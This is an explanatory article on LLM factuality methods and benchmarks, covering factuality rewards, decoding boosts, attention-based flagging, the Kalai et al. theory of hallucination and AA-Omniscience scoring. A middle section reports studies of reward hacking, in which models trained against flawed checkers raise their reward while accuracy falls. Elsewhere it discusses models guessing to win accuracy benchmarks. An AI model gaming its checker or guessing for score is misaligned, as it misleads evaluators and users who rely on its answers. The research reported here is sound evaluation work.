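On long answers, the binary reward was only about 3 points better than the VeriScore baseline, although the gap was 9 points for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The difference in general quality was larger. But the baseline seems to have lacked a relevance term, and its drop on AlpacaEval resembles what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw when they removed that term from their own reward. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against their full reward.

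Training with the binary reward also lowered some other scores. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model's correct answers fell from about 49% to 44% when it was free to decline. It did as well as before when it had to answer, so it had not lost the knowledge. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 87.2 to 85.2. The researchers used ability tests to limit the losses as well as to report them, stopping training if any score fell by more than 10%. A developer who trained for longer might see larger losses.

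### The same three answers under each reward

Suppose someone asks when the Calder Street pool reopened, and the checker has the council's note, which gives May 2025. The table scores three possible replies. For the three-term reward, λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1, and the judge model is assumed to rank only the correct reply above the original model's answer.

| Reply | Precision, detail and relevance | Correct or not | TruthRL | Binary reward |
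|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It reopened in May 2025." | 0.61 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| "The pool opened in 1964 and has six lanes. The council closed it in March 2023 because of a leaking roof, and it reopened in May 2024." | 0.68 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The detailed reply contains five claims, four of them supported, so it earns 4 ÷ 6 + 0.01 × log 5, or 0.68. The correct reply earns 1 ÷ 2 + 0.01 × log 2 + 0.1, or 0.61. The reward with three terms therefore gives the highest score to the only reply that gets the date wrong. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed it for questions that need several paragraphs, where the 1 added to the denominator has little effect. Even then, one wrong date among fifty claims lowers the reward by only about 0.02, however important the date is.

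The binary reward is zero for the wrong date, but it is the same for the correct reply and "I don't know". TruthRL rewards the correct reply most, "I don't know" less, and the wrong date least, which is the order most users would choose. However, it needs a reference answer for every training question, and a request for a biography doesn't have one.

### Training against an imperfect checker

A checker that is wrong about 7% of claims, as SAFE probably was, can still give a fair estimate of a model's error rate. Using it as a training reward is riskier, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score well only because the checker made a mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises while the quality it should measure falls.

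*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how the choice of checker affects models trained on checklists for medical and scientific answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the reward rose sharply, but a separate panel of judges saw much less improvement. On medical answers, the panel rejected about 39% of the points that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited at the start, and this share grew by about 25 percentage points during training. With a stronger checker, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the reward and the panel's scores rose together.

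Training against a flawed checker doesn't always make answers less accurate. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that the checker accepted rose while the share that were correct fell. From a different starting point, both rose, even though the model could already produce answers that fooled the checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a small model against seven deliberately weakened checkers while an exact one scored every answer. Flaws that left the answers in the right order, including those of a judge model, did no harm. This makes sense because training depends on how answers compare, and marking every answer down by the same amount doesn't change the comparison.

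A checker that is too strict can also disrupt the intended order of rewards. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with simple rules, the trained model declined nearly every question. It answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly, and its overall score implies that it answered essentially none correctly. The rules probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which made declining the best choice even on easy questions.

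Simple mistakes in setting up a reward can do as much damage as a weak checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that one published method, KnowRL, looked up evidence by Wikipedia page title, which doesn't work when the prompt is a question. Another part of the reward depended on tags the model never produced.

These problems make it important to grade a trained model with something other than its training checker.

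| Method | Checker during training | Final grader |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, detail and relevance | Fast VeriScore with Llama-3.3-70B; the original Llama-3.1-8B for relevance | Original VeriScore with its own trained models; GPT-4o for relevance |
| TruthRL | Judge model with reference answers | Llama-3.3-70B, then Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B |
| Binary reward | Qwen3-32B, looking for contradictions | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, claim by claim |

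Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for the reward and the final score but the same procedure, VeriScore, so a weakness in it could have inflated both. Because of the cost, they did not have people check the answers. The binary reward has better evidence on this point, since its graders came from another developer and checked whether claims were supported, which is stricter than checking that nothing contradicted them. For TruthRL, the rate of wrong answers on CRAG was between 18% and 20% with all three graders. All three relied on the same reference answers, but comparing a short answer with a reference is much easier than checking a biography.

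### Raising the probability of words in the source

Training needs many graphics processors and can change the model's behavior on any task. Decoding methods act only while the model generates text. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

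Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, change the logits just before that choice, to favour tokens that occur in a supplied document. They borrowed the idea from watermarking, which makes a model slightly favour certain words so that software can later recognise its text. Their method has four steps:

1. List the tokens that occur in the supplied text.
2. Calculate the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the text, and measure how much they differ. The measure, D, runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).
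3. Set the boost to δmin + (δmax − δmin) × D, where δmin and δmax are the smallest and largest boosts allowed.
4. At each step of writing, add the boost to the logit of every token on the list, recalculate the probabilities and choose a token.

A simpler "static" version uses a fixed boost and skips steps 2 and 3. A "token-aware" version gives larger boosts to more relevant tokens. It calculates relevance from the model's attention to each token in the source (60%) and the token's similarity in meaning to the source as a whole (40%).

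For example, suppose a model with the council's note has written "The pool reopened in May" and three years are possible. D is 0.5 and the boost can range from 0 to 2, so the boost is 1. The note contains 2025, when the pool reopened, and 2023, when it closed. It does not contain 2024. (The logits are invented, and the example treats each year as one token.)

| Next token | Logit | Original probability | After an equal boost | After a token-aware boost |
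|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.0 | 55% | 31% | 23% |
| 2025 | 1.5 | 33% | 51% | 69% |
| 2023 | 0.5 | 12% | 19% | 8% |

The equal boost makes the right year the most likely, but it also raises the probability of 2023, because the method boosts words from the source whether or not the source supports the resulting claim. The token-aware column assumes relevance weights of 1.6 for 2025 and 0.4 for 2023, which correct this. With less accurate weights, the model could still combine words from the note into a false sentence.

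### Results, and what happens when the text is wrong

Zhang, Ye and colleagues compared the method with three earlier decoding methods on three models from 2023 and 2024. On XSum, the collection of BBC articles, they measured factual consistency with a trained classifier called FactKB. The best version of their method scored 55 to 67 out of 100, depending on the model, while the best earlier method scored 39 to 52. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, where every model already scored above 94 with an earlier method, the gains were at most about 3 points.

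The main results don't include ordinary decoding, so they show that the method often beat the alternatives but not how much it improved the models. They also don't show how much of the gain came from copying. Although the method has no checker that could also be used to grade it, it makes the output share more words with the source, which may raise its automatic scores. The ratings by three human experts are therefore useful. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the token-aware version 4.31 for faithfulness, compared with 4.03 for AdaCAD, the better of the two alternatives they rated. Fluency was about the same.

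The researchers estimate that the method adds less than 0.01% to the computation per token. But it requires access to the model's logits, so people who use a closed model through a company's interface usually can't apply it. The size of the boost also needs tuning, because summaries got worse when it was too large.

The method doesn't test whether the supplied text is true. If the council had misprinted the reopening date, the boost would favour the misprint. The adaptive versions could make this worse because they boost most when the text changes the model's predictions most. A large change can occur because the text contradicts something the model had learned correctly.

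The researchers tested Context-Fidelity Boosting on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages altered to conflict with what models learned in training. Answers count as correct if they follow the passage. AdaCAD, which suppresses the model's own memory, scored 74% to 87%, while the best version of Context-Fidelity Boosting scored 26% to 36%. On questions where the passage did not conflict with the model's memory, Context-Fidelity Boosting was ahead on all three models, scoring 60% to 73%.

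A low score on NQ-Swap probably means that the boost was too weak to override what the model had learned in training, not that it protects against false documents. That weakness matters when the document is right and the model is out of date. In one example, a passage gave a 2012 measurement of the Great Wall of China as 21,196 kilometres. Ordinary decoding produced the older figure of 8,850 kilometres, and the boosted model gave the new one, but the NQ-Swap results suggest that it would often fail on such questions. The human ratings are hard to reconcile with those results, because half of the examples the experts rated came from NQ-Swap.

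### Using attention to flag sentences in clinical summaries

Software can also warn readers about sentences that seem poorly supported, without changing the text. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. Its method, ClinTrace, uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token influences the one the model is writing.

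For each token in the summary, ClinTrace averages the attention weights from all parts of the model and adds them up for each sentence in the source. The highest total is the token's groundedness score, and a summary sentence's score is usually the average over its tokens. Scores are higher when the model's attention is concentrated on one source sentence than when it is spread out. The software can withhold the lowest-scoring sentences and send them to a clinician.

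This worked fairly well with HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model trained further on medical data. When ClinTrace withheld the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences, the share of faithful sentences among the rest rose from 61.7% to 72.6%. Out of 100 sentences, it would have withheld about 16 unfaithful ones and 4 faithful ones. But about 22 of the remaining 80 would still have been unfaithful, so a clinician could not safely check only the withheld ones. Withholding 60% raised the faithful share to 80.4% but also removed nearly half of the faithful sentences.

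The method worked poorly with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. Its AUROC, which here is the chance that a faithful sentence scores higher than an unfaithful one, was 77% for HuatuoGPT but only 59% for Qwen3, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing the sentences' meanings with an ordinary text-similarity model did better for Qwen3, at 70%, and equally well for HuatuoGPT. The 59% is also inflated, because the researchers chose the best of six ways to combine the token scores for each model after seeing the results. With the plain average, which worked best for HuatuoGPT, Qwen3 scored 52%.

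Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training makes a model's attention more focused and so more informative. That is plausible, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish it. A hospital would need to test the method on its own model before relying on it.

Claude Opus 4.6, not the detector, judged whether each sentence was faithful to the source, and the researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand. It counted partly supported sentences as unfaithful, which helps explain why more than a third of each model's output failed.

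Attention shows which parts of the source a model attended to, but not whether it used the information correctly. A model might well attend to the sentence with the correct date and still wrongly write that the Calder Street pool reopened in May 2024, and ClinTrace would then give the summary a high score. A checker that compares the finished sentence with the source is more likely to catch that error. Some systems use such a checker's score to decide whether to rewrite the text, as *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) does.

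## Guessing and declining to answer: the AA-Omniscience test

Wei and colleagues trained models to decline questions they would probably get wrong. Most public tests don't reward this, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that this scoring is a large part of why models still make things up. They also explain why training on text produces false statements.

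In "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Why training on text produces errors

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text in which statements aren't marked as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models improve because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

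Kalai and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, which holds even if every statement in the training text is true. A model can avoid errors by always saying "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents, but either way it imitates the text as a whole poorly. To account for such models, the theorem connects errors to how well a model imitates the text.

The connection is a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements are true ones from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used for this task. Let E be the number of possible errors and V the number of valid statements. A program accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. It can go wrong in two ways:

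- **Accepting errors.** If the program accepts a share *a* of all possible errors, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/E. Together they make up at least a share *a* of what the model writes.
- **Rejecting true statements.** Suppose the rejected statements make up a share *b* of the training text. A model that imitates the text well will also produce statements below the cutoff about a share *b* of the time. True statements can account for at most V/E of that, since there are V of them and each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest must be errors.

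The model's error rate is therefore at least *a* + *b* − V/E − δ, where δ measures how far the model's output departs from the training text at that cutoff. Because the test is half true statements and half errors, the program's misclassification rate is (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2, which gives the theorem:

> error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V ÷ E − δ

A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V ÷ E is about 0.5%. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. If the program misclassified 20% of birthday claims and δ was 1% (both figures are invented), the model would state a wrong birthday at least 38% of the time.

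Facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, allow a simpler estimate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a survey belong to species recorded only once, about a fifth of further sightings should be of species not yet recorded. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once indicates how many others are missing from the text.

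Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, although the answer can be worked out from the prompt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's mistake to the model being poorly suited to the task. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which should push error rates above the theorem's minimum.

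### When a guess pays

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but a test that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else discourages this. A guess with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while declining scores zero. Even a birthday guessed at random is right about once in 365 tries. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

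They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, *t*, and that a wrong answer cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns 1 and declining earns 0. The average score for answering is then:

> p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, or p − pt > t − pt. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. A model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

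| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but this is a slip. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two thirds.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions so that a model can adjust to it. When the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores better depends on how large the penalty is. Stating it could allow one model to do best under every penalty, and testers could check whether the model declines more often as the threshold rises. They also want this scoring added to the tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would have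 little influence beside hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

OpenAI illustrates the problem using results from two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table can be derived from the others.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | 24% | 46% |
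| Net score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

For every 100 questions, the older o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini but got only two more right. That gives o4-mini the higher accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that declined every question would have beaten both. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing.

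### Objections and replies

Guessing provably gets the best score on such tests, but this doesn't prove that developers train models to get the best score. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined half the questions, while accuracy tests still dominated. The evidence about rewards used in training is stronger. When Wei and colleagues scored declining the same as a wrong answer, their model almost never declined. Leaderboards probably also push developers toward models that guess, but nobody has measured how strongly.

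Another objection concerns what the theory counts as true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends a 2024 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 paper defines a "fact" as a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. That definition is closer to faithfulness than to factuality. The 2025 paper avoids the problem by separating valid statements from errors directly and assuming that the training text contains only valid ones. This assumption is unrealistic, but dropping it should raise the predicted error rates.

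Kalai and colleagues reject the common conclusion that results like these make hallucinations inevitable, because the theorem covers only models that closely imitate their training text. A system with a database of answers and a calculator, which said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for most requests. Other theoretical work they cite shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones.

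Web search is a more practical way to supply missing facts, but the incentive to guess remains when a search doesn't settle the question. Search also doesn't help a model count letters.

The threshold rule also needs a model that can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than answering correctly: a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with some ability has to estimate its confidence. However, the paper reproduces a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Later training can therefore make the confidence estimates that the rule depends on less accurate.

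Finally, a score with three outcomes ignores how serious an error is and can't account for hedged answers such as "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that three categories are better than two.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with this argument in mind. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

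The agent took facts from authoritative and recent publications and turned each into a question with one short, exact answer. It then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Artificial Analysis tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 throughout may have produced wording that suits GPT-5 models.

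Models answer without documents or tools. The prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, which Kalai and colleagues recommend doing. A grading model then puts each answer into one of four categories. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

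If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

- accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers it by as much as a correct answer raises it, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being correct is above 50%. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so multiplying it by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the proportion of all questions answered wrongly. The table gives this proportion for four models from the launch. The fourth column and the net scores for GPT-5 and Haiku are calculated from rounded figures.

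| November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), concluded that all the others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. This finding applies to difficult questions, chosen so that only an expert would know the answer, and not to everyday ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

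A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the break-even confidence to one third. A model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always declined would still score 0.

### Almost equal scores, very different errors

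Two models can reach the same net score in opposite ways. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70.0%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 48.3% and 4.3%. Fable 5.1 failed to answer 31.6% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 70.0% of those, or 22.1% of all questions.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68.4% | 48.3% |
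| Wrong, of all questions | 22.1% | 2.2% |
| Partial or declined | 9.5% | 49.5% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 46 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 0.5 | 57 | 47 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 42 |

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives 20 more correct answers than Argon and 20 more wrong ones. If we ignore partial answers, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers is wrong, compared with about one in 23 of Argon's. Someone who will check every answer may prefer Fable 5.1 because it gives more correct ones, but Argon is the better choice for anyone who will act on the answers without checking. The last two rows assume that the models would behave the same under any penalty, but Fable 5.1 might decline more often if its instructions stated a high one.

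Artificial Analysis (2026) published slightly different figures for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, with an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. These give a net score of 43, with 24% of all questions answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, listed a hallucination rate of 4% for Argon in December 2026. At that rate, Argon answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy.

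Claude Fable 5.2 led that page with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference means that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore around 57%, which seems high for the model with the best score. Other models may have contributed to this result, because Anthropic's system passes some requests that it flags for safety to a different Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions.

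### What the hallucination rate hides

A low rate can mean that a model hardly answers anything, as with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the questions from Bang and colleagues. Artificial Analysis once listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%, but that figure doesn't show whether the model gets anything right.

The rate can also rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 67 of 100 questions right and 24 wrong, and declines nine. Its rate is 24 ÷ 33, or 73%. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it declined and gets it right, the rate rises to 24 ÷ 32, or 75%, even though it gives no more wrong answers.

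This affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. In the example, the extra correct answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy but subtracts 0.11 because the hallucination rate rises, so the model's index score falls by 0.01 points. The net score always rises with an additional correct answer, so it doesn't have this flaw.

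The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was less paradoxical but equally easy to misread. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers rose by almost exactly the same amount, from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, and the net score stayed the same. The hallucination rate, however, rose nine points, from 63.6% to 72.6%, which makes the decline in reliability look more serious than it was.

### A new grader and new questions

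Scores have also changed over time for unchanged models. In June 2026, Fable 5 had a net score of 40 and, as The Decoder reported, a hallucination rate of 55%. By September, Artificial Analysis listed its hallucination rate as 63.6%, which, combined with its accuracy of 65.4%, implies a net score of 43.

The most likely cause is a change of grader. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgment. The June figures imply an accuracy of about 61% and wrong answers to about 21% of all questions. Accuracy therefore rose by about four points, while the share of wrong answers rose by less than one. The new grader probably accepted many answers that the old one had marked as partially correct. With fewer answers in its denominator, the hallucination rate rose by almost nine points. Artificial Analysis's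 description of the effect on scores as small referred to the overall Intelligence Index, where most models moved by less than a point.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which cut the set to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and the company warns against comparing the two versions. The difference between the top score of 4.8 in November 2025 and Fable 5.2's 67 is therefore not a reliable measure of a year's progress, although the improvement is far too large for the change in questions to explain.

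Artificial Analysis again published a sample of the questions and kept the rest private. When version 1.1 came out, scores on the two groups differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models, so the public questions are a fair sample for anyone who wants to run the test. If a gap opened later, it would suggest that developers had trained on the public questions.

### Recall without documents

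AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers. A model summarizing the council's note about the Calder Street pool doesn't need to remember when the pool reopened. The risk is that its summary will be unfaithful to the note, and declining to answer would rarely help. A model can do well on AA-Omniscience and still summarize badly. Grok 4 was among the three models with a positive net score in November 2025, but its hallucination rate on Vectara's new summary test was over 10%. Similarly, Argon's 4% doesn't mean that 4% of its summaries contain an error. Artificial Analysis uses other tests for work with documents, including one on legal tasks that gives no credit for work if it contains a material claim that conflicts with the source documents.

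A model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. In the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user asking about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that has never heard of it might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may work well with search tools because they can recognise when to look something up. That is plausible, but AA-Omniscience gives models no search tool, so it measures only whether they decline to answer.

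## Racing and weather reports: what an accurate answer leaves out

AA-Omniscience records when a model declines a question. A long answer can leave out a fact without any such sign, and a checker that examines only the answer's claims won't detect the omission. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 showed fewer correct claims per answer, but not whether the missing ones mattered. F1@K uses a target number of facts. Jafari and colleagues object to basing that target on how much models usually write, which can't show how many facts a good answer needs.

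An exact measure of coverage requires a list of every fact an answer should contain. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) derived such lists from Formula 1 timing data.

### From lap times to a list of facts

Formula 1 teams decide when a driver should stop for new tyres and which type of tyre, or compound, to fit. Santillana wrote rules that work out these decisions from the timing data. The rules also find undercuts, in which a driver stops before a rival and uses the fresh tyres to get ahead, and overcuts, in which a driver gains by stopping later. For both, the rules count only pairs of drivers who were close together on the track, so that the timing of the stops explains most of the change in the gap.

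This produced 7,253 cases from 157 races between 2018 and 2026. In each case, a model receives a summary of the data and is asked in English, Spanish or Portuguese to explain a decision. For an undercut or overcut, the list has five facts: the lap on which each of the two drivers stopped, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time it gained. For a driver's tyre strategy, the list has the number of stops, their laps, the changes of compound and the finishing position.

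A language model extracts the claims from an answer and sorts them into types such as "pit lap" and "time gained". A program then compares each claim with the data and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Unverifiable claims count against precision. The combined score, F1, uses the same formula as F1@K, but with exact coverage of the listed facts in place of a target number. An answer that correctly states one of the five facts about an overcut and makes no other claims has perfect precision but an F1 of 0.33.

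In one of Santillana's examples, gpt-5.4-mini wrote that Max Verstappen's overcut on George Russell had failed, although the data recorded it as successful. The checker caught this error and marked six of the answer's eight claims as supported. The answer also said that Russell had stopped first, although it gave lap 12 for Verstappen's stop and lap 13 for Russell's. None of the checker's claim types covers who stopped first. Stopping a lap earlier would normally make Verstappen's move an undercut, so the overcut label in the data may also be wrong, unless it refers to a later pair of stops.

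### How far coverage changes the ranking

Santillana compared six models on a sample of 207 cases from races after 2024.

| Model | Precision, Portuguese | Coverage, Portuguese | F1, Portuguese | Precision, English | Coverage, English | F1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 |
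| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

Santillana's main example is grok-4.3 in Portuguese, which has the highest precision and the lowest F1. But its precision is only 0.001 higher than gpt-5.5's, and the five lowest F1 scores are within 0.04 of each other, so chance could easily explain why it ranks first on precision and last on F1. In English, grok-4.3 has the highest F1.

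The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are better evidence that coverage matters. The model had the lowest precision but the highest F1 in both Spanish and Portuguese, with an F1 lead of 0.18 in Portuguese. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked last on precision but third on F1. Ranking by precision alone therefore undervalued at least one model with much fuller answers in each language. This doesn't show that precise models generally leave out more, since the two most precise models in English also had the two highest F1 scores.

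Some of the English scores are less comparable than they look. A content filter blocked 71 English prompts, about a third, for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so their scores come from fewer cases. Santillana doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro's English precision is 0.824 in the main results but 0.901 in a separate comparison of extractors, a difference larger than most of the gaps between models.

The evidence for the checker is mixed. It gave perfect precision to template-generated texts with true statements, and 0.593 to versions with deliberate errors. When DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced an OpenAI model in extracting the claims, the models' ranking stayed the same and the scores of individual answers correlated at 0.82 with the original scores. But on 120 explanations, the checker's scores correlated at only 0.55 with ratings from gpt-5.5, which was also one of the models under test. Santillana worked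 alone and had no people rate the answers, so it is unclear whether readers would agree with the scores.

### A prompt that asks for every fact

The original prompt asked for an explanation based only on the data and did not specify a length, so low coverage might have meant only that the models were being brief. To test this, Santillana told five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Mean coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

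Most of that fall came from grok-4.3, whose coverage dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. The mean for the other four models fell only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52. Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-5.4-mini each improved by about 0.1, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-5.5 got worse.

Santillana concludes that the models wrote more without adding the facts that mattered, and that this lowered their precision. But precision rose for four of the models and stayed the same for grok-4.3. It is also odd that a model would state a third as many of the listed facts when told to state them all. A scoring fault may be the cause. Santillana reports that failed extractions at one point counted as zero, which lowered coverage and reversed a ranking until a second round of scoring. The number of claims per answer might help explain the drop, but Santillana doesn't give it for this prompt.

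With the new prompt, grok-4.3 fell from first to last on F1 in English. If that result is real, a coverage ranking depends as much on the prompt's wording as on the model.

### Weather forecasts

Santillana repeated the comparison with public forecast data from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, using 150 records in each language and the same models except Claude. Each record gives the temperature, wind, chance of rain or snow, and state of the sky.

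Grok-4.3 had the highest precision in all three languages, at 0.94 to 0.98, but it covered only about half of the facts and never had the highest F1. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision, 0.864, but by far the highest F1, 0.857. In Portuguese, its precision and F1 were both the lowest.

Santillana describes the effect as milder for weather than for racing because a weather record has fewer facts to omit. But some models covered no more of the facts for weather than for racing. For example, gpt-5.5 covered 51% of the weather facts in English and 53% of the racing facts. The score also gives every fact equal weight, so omitting wind strong enough for a storm warning lowers the score no more than omitting a cloudy sky.

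### Models that learned the template

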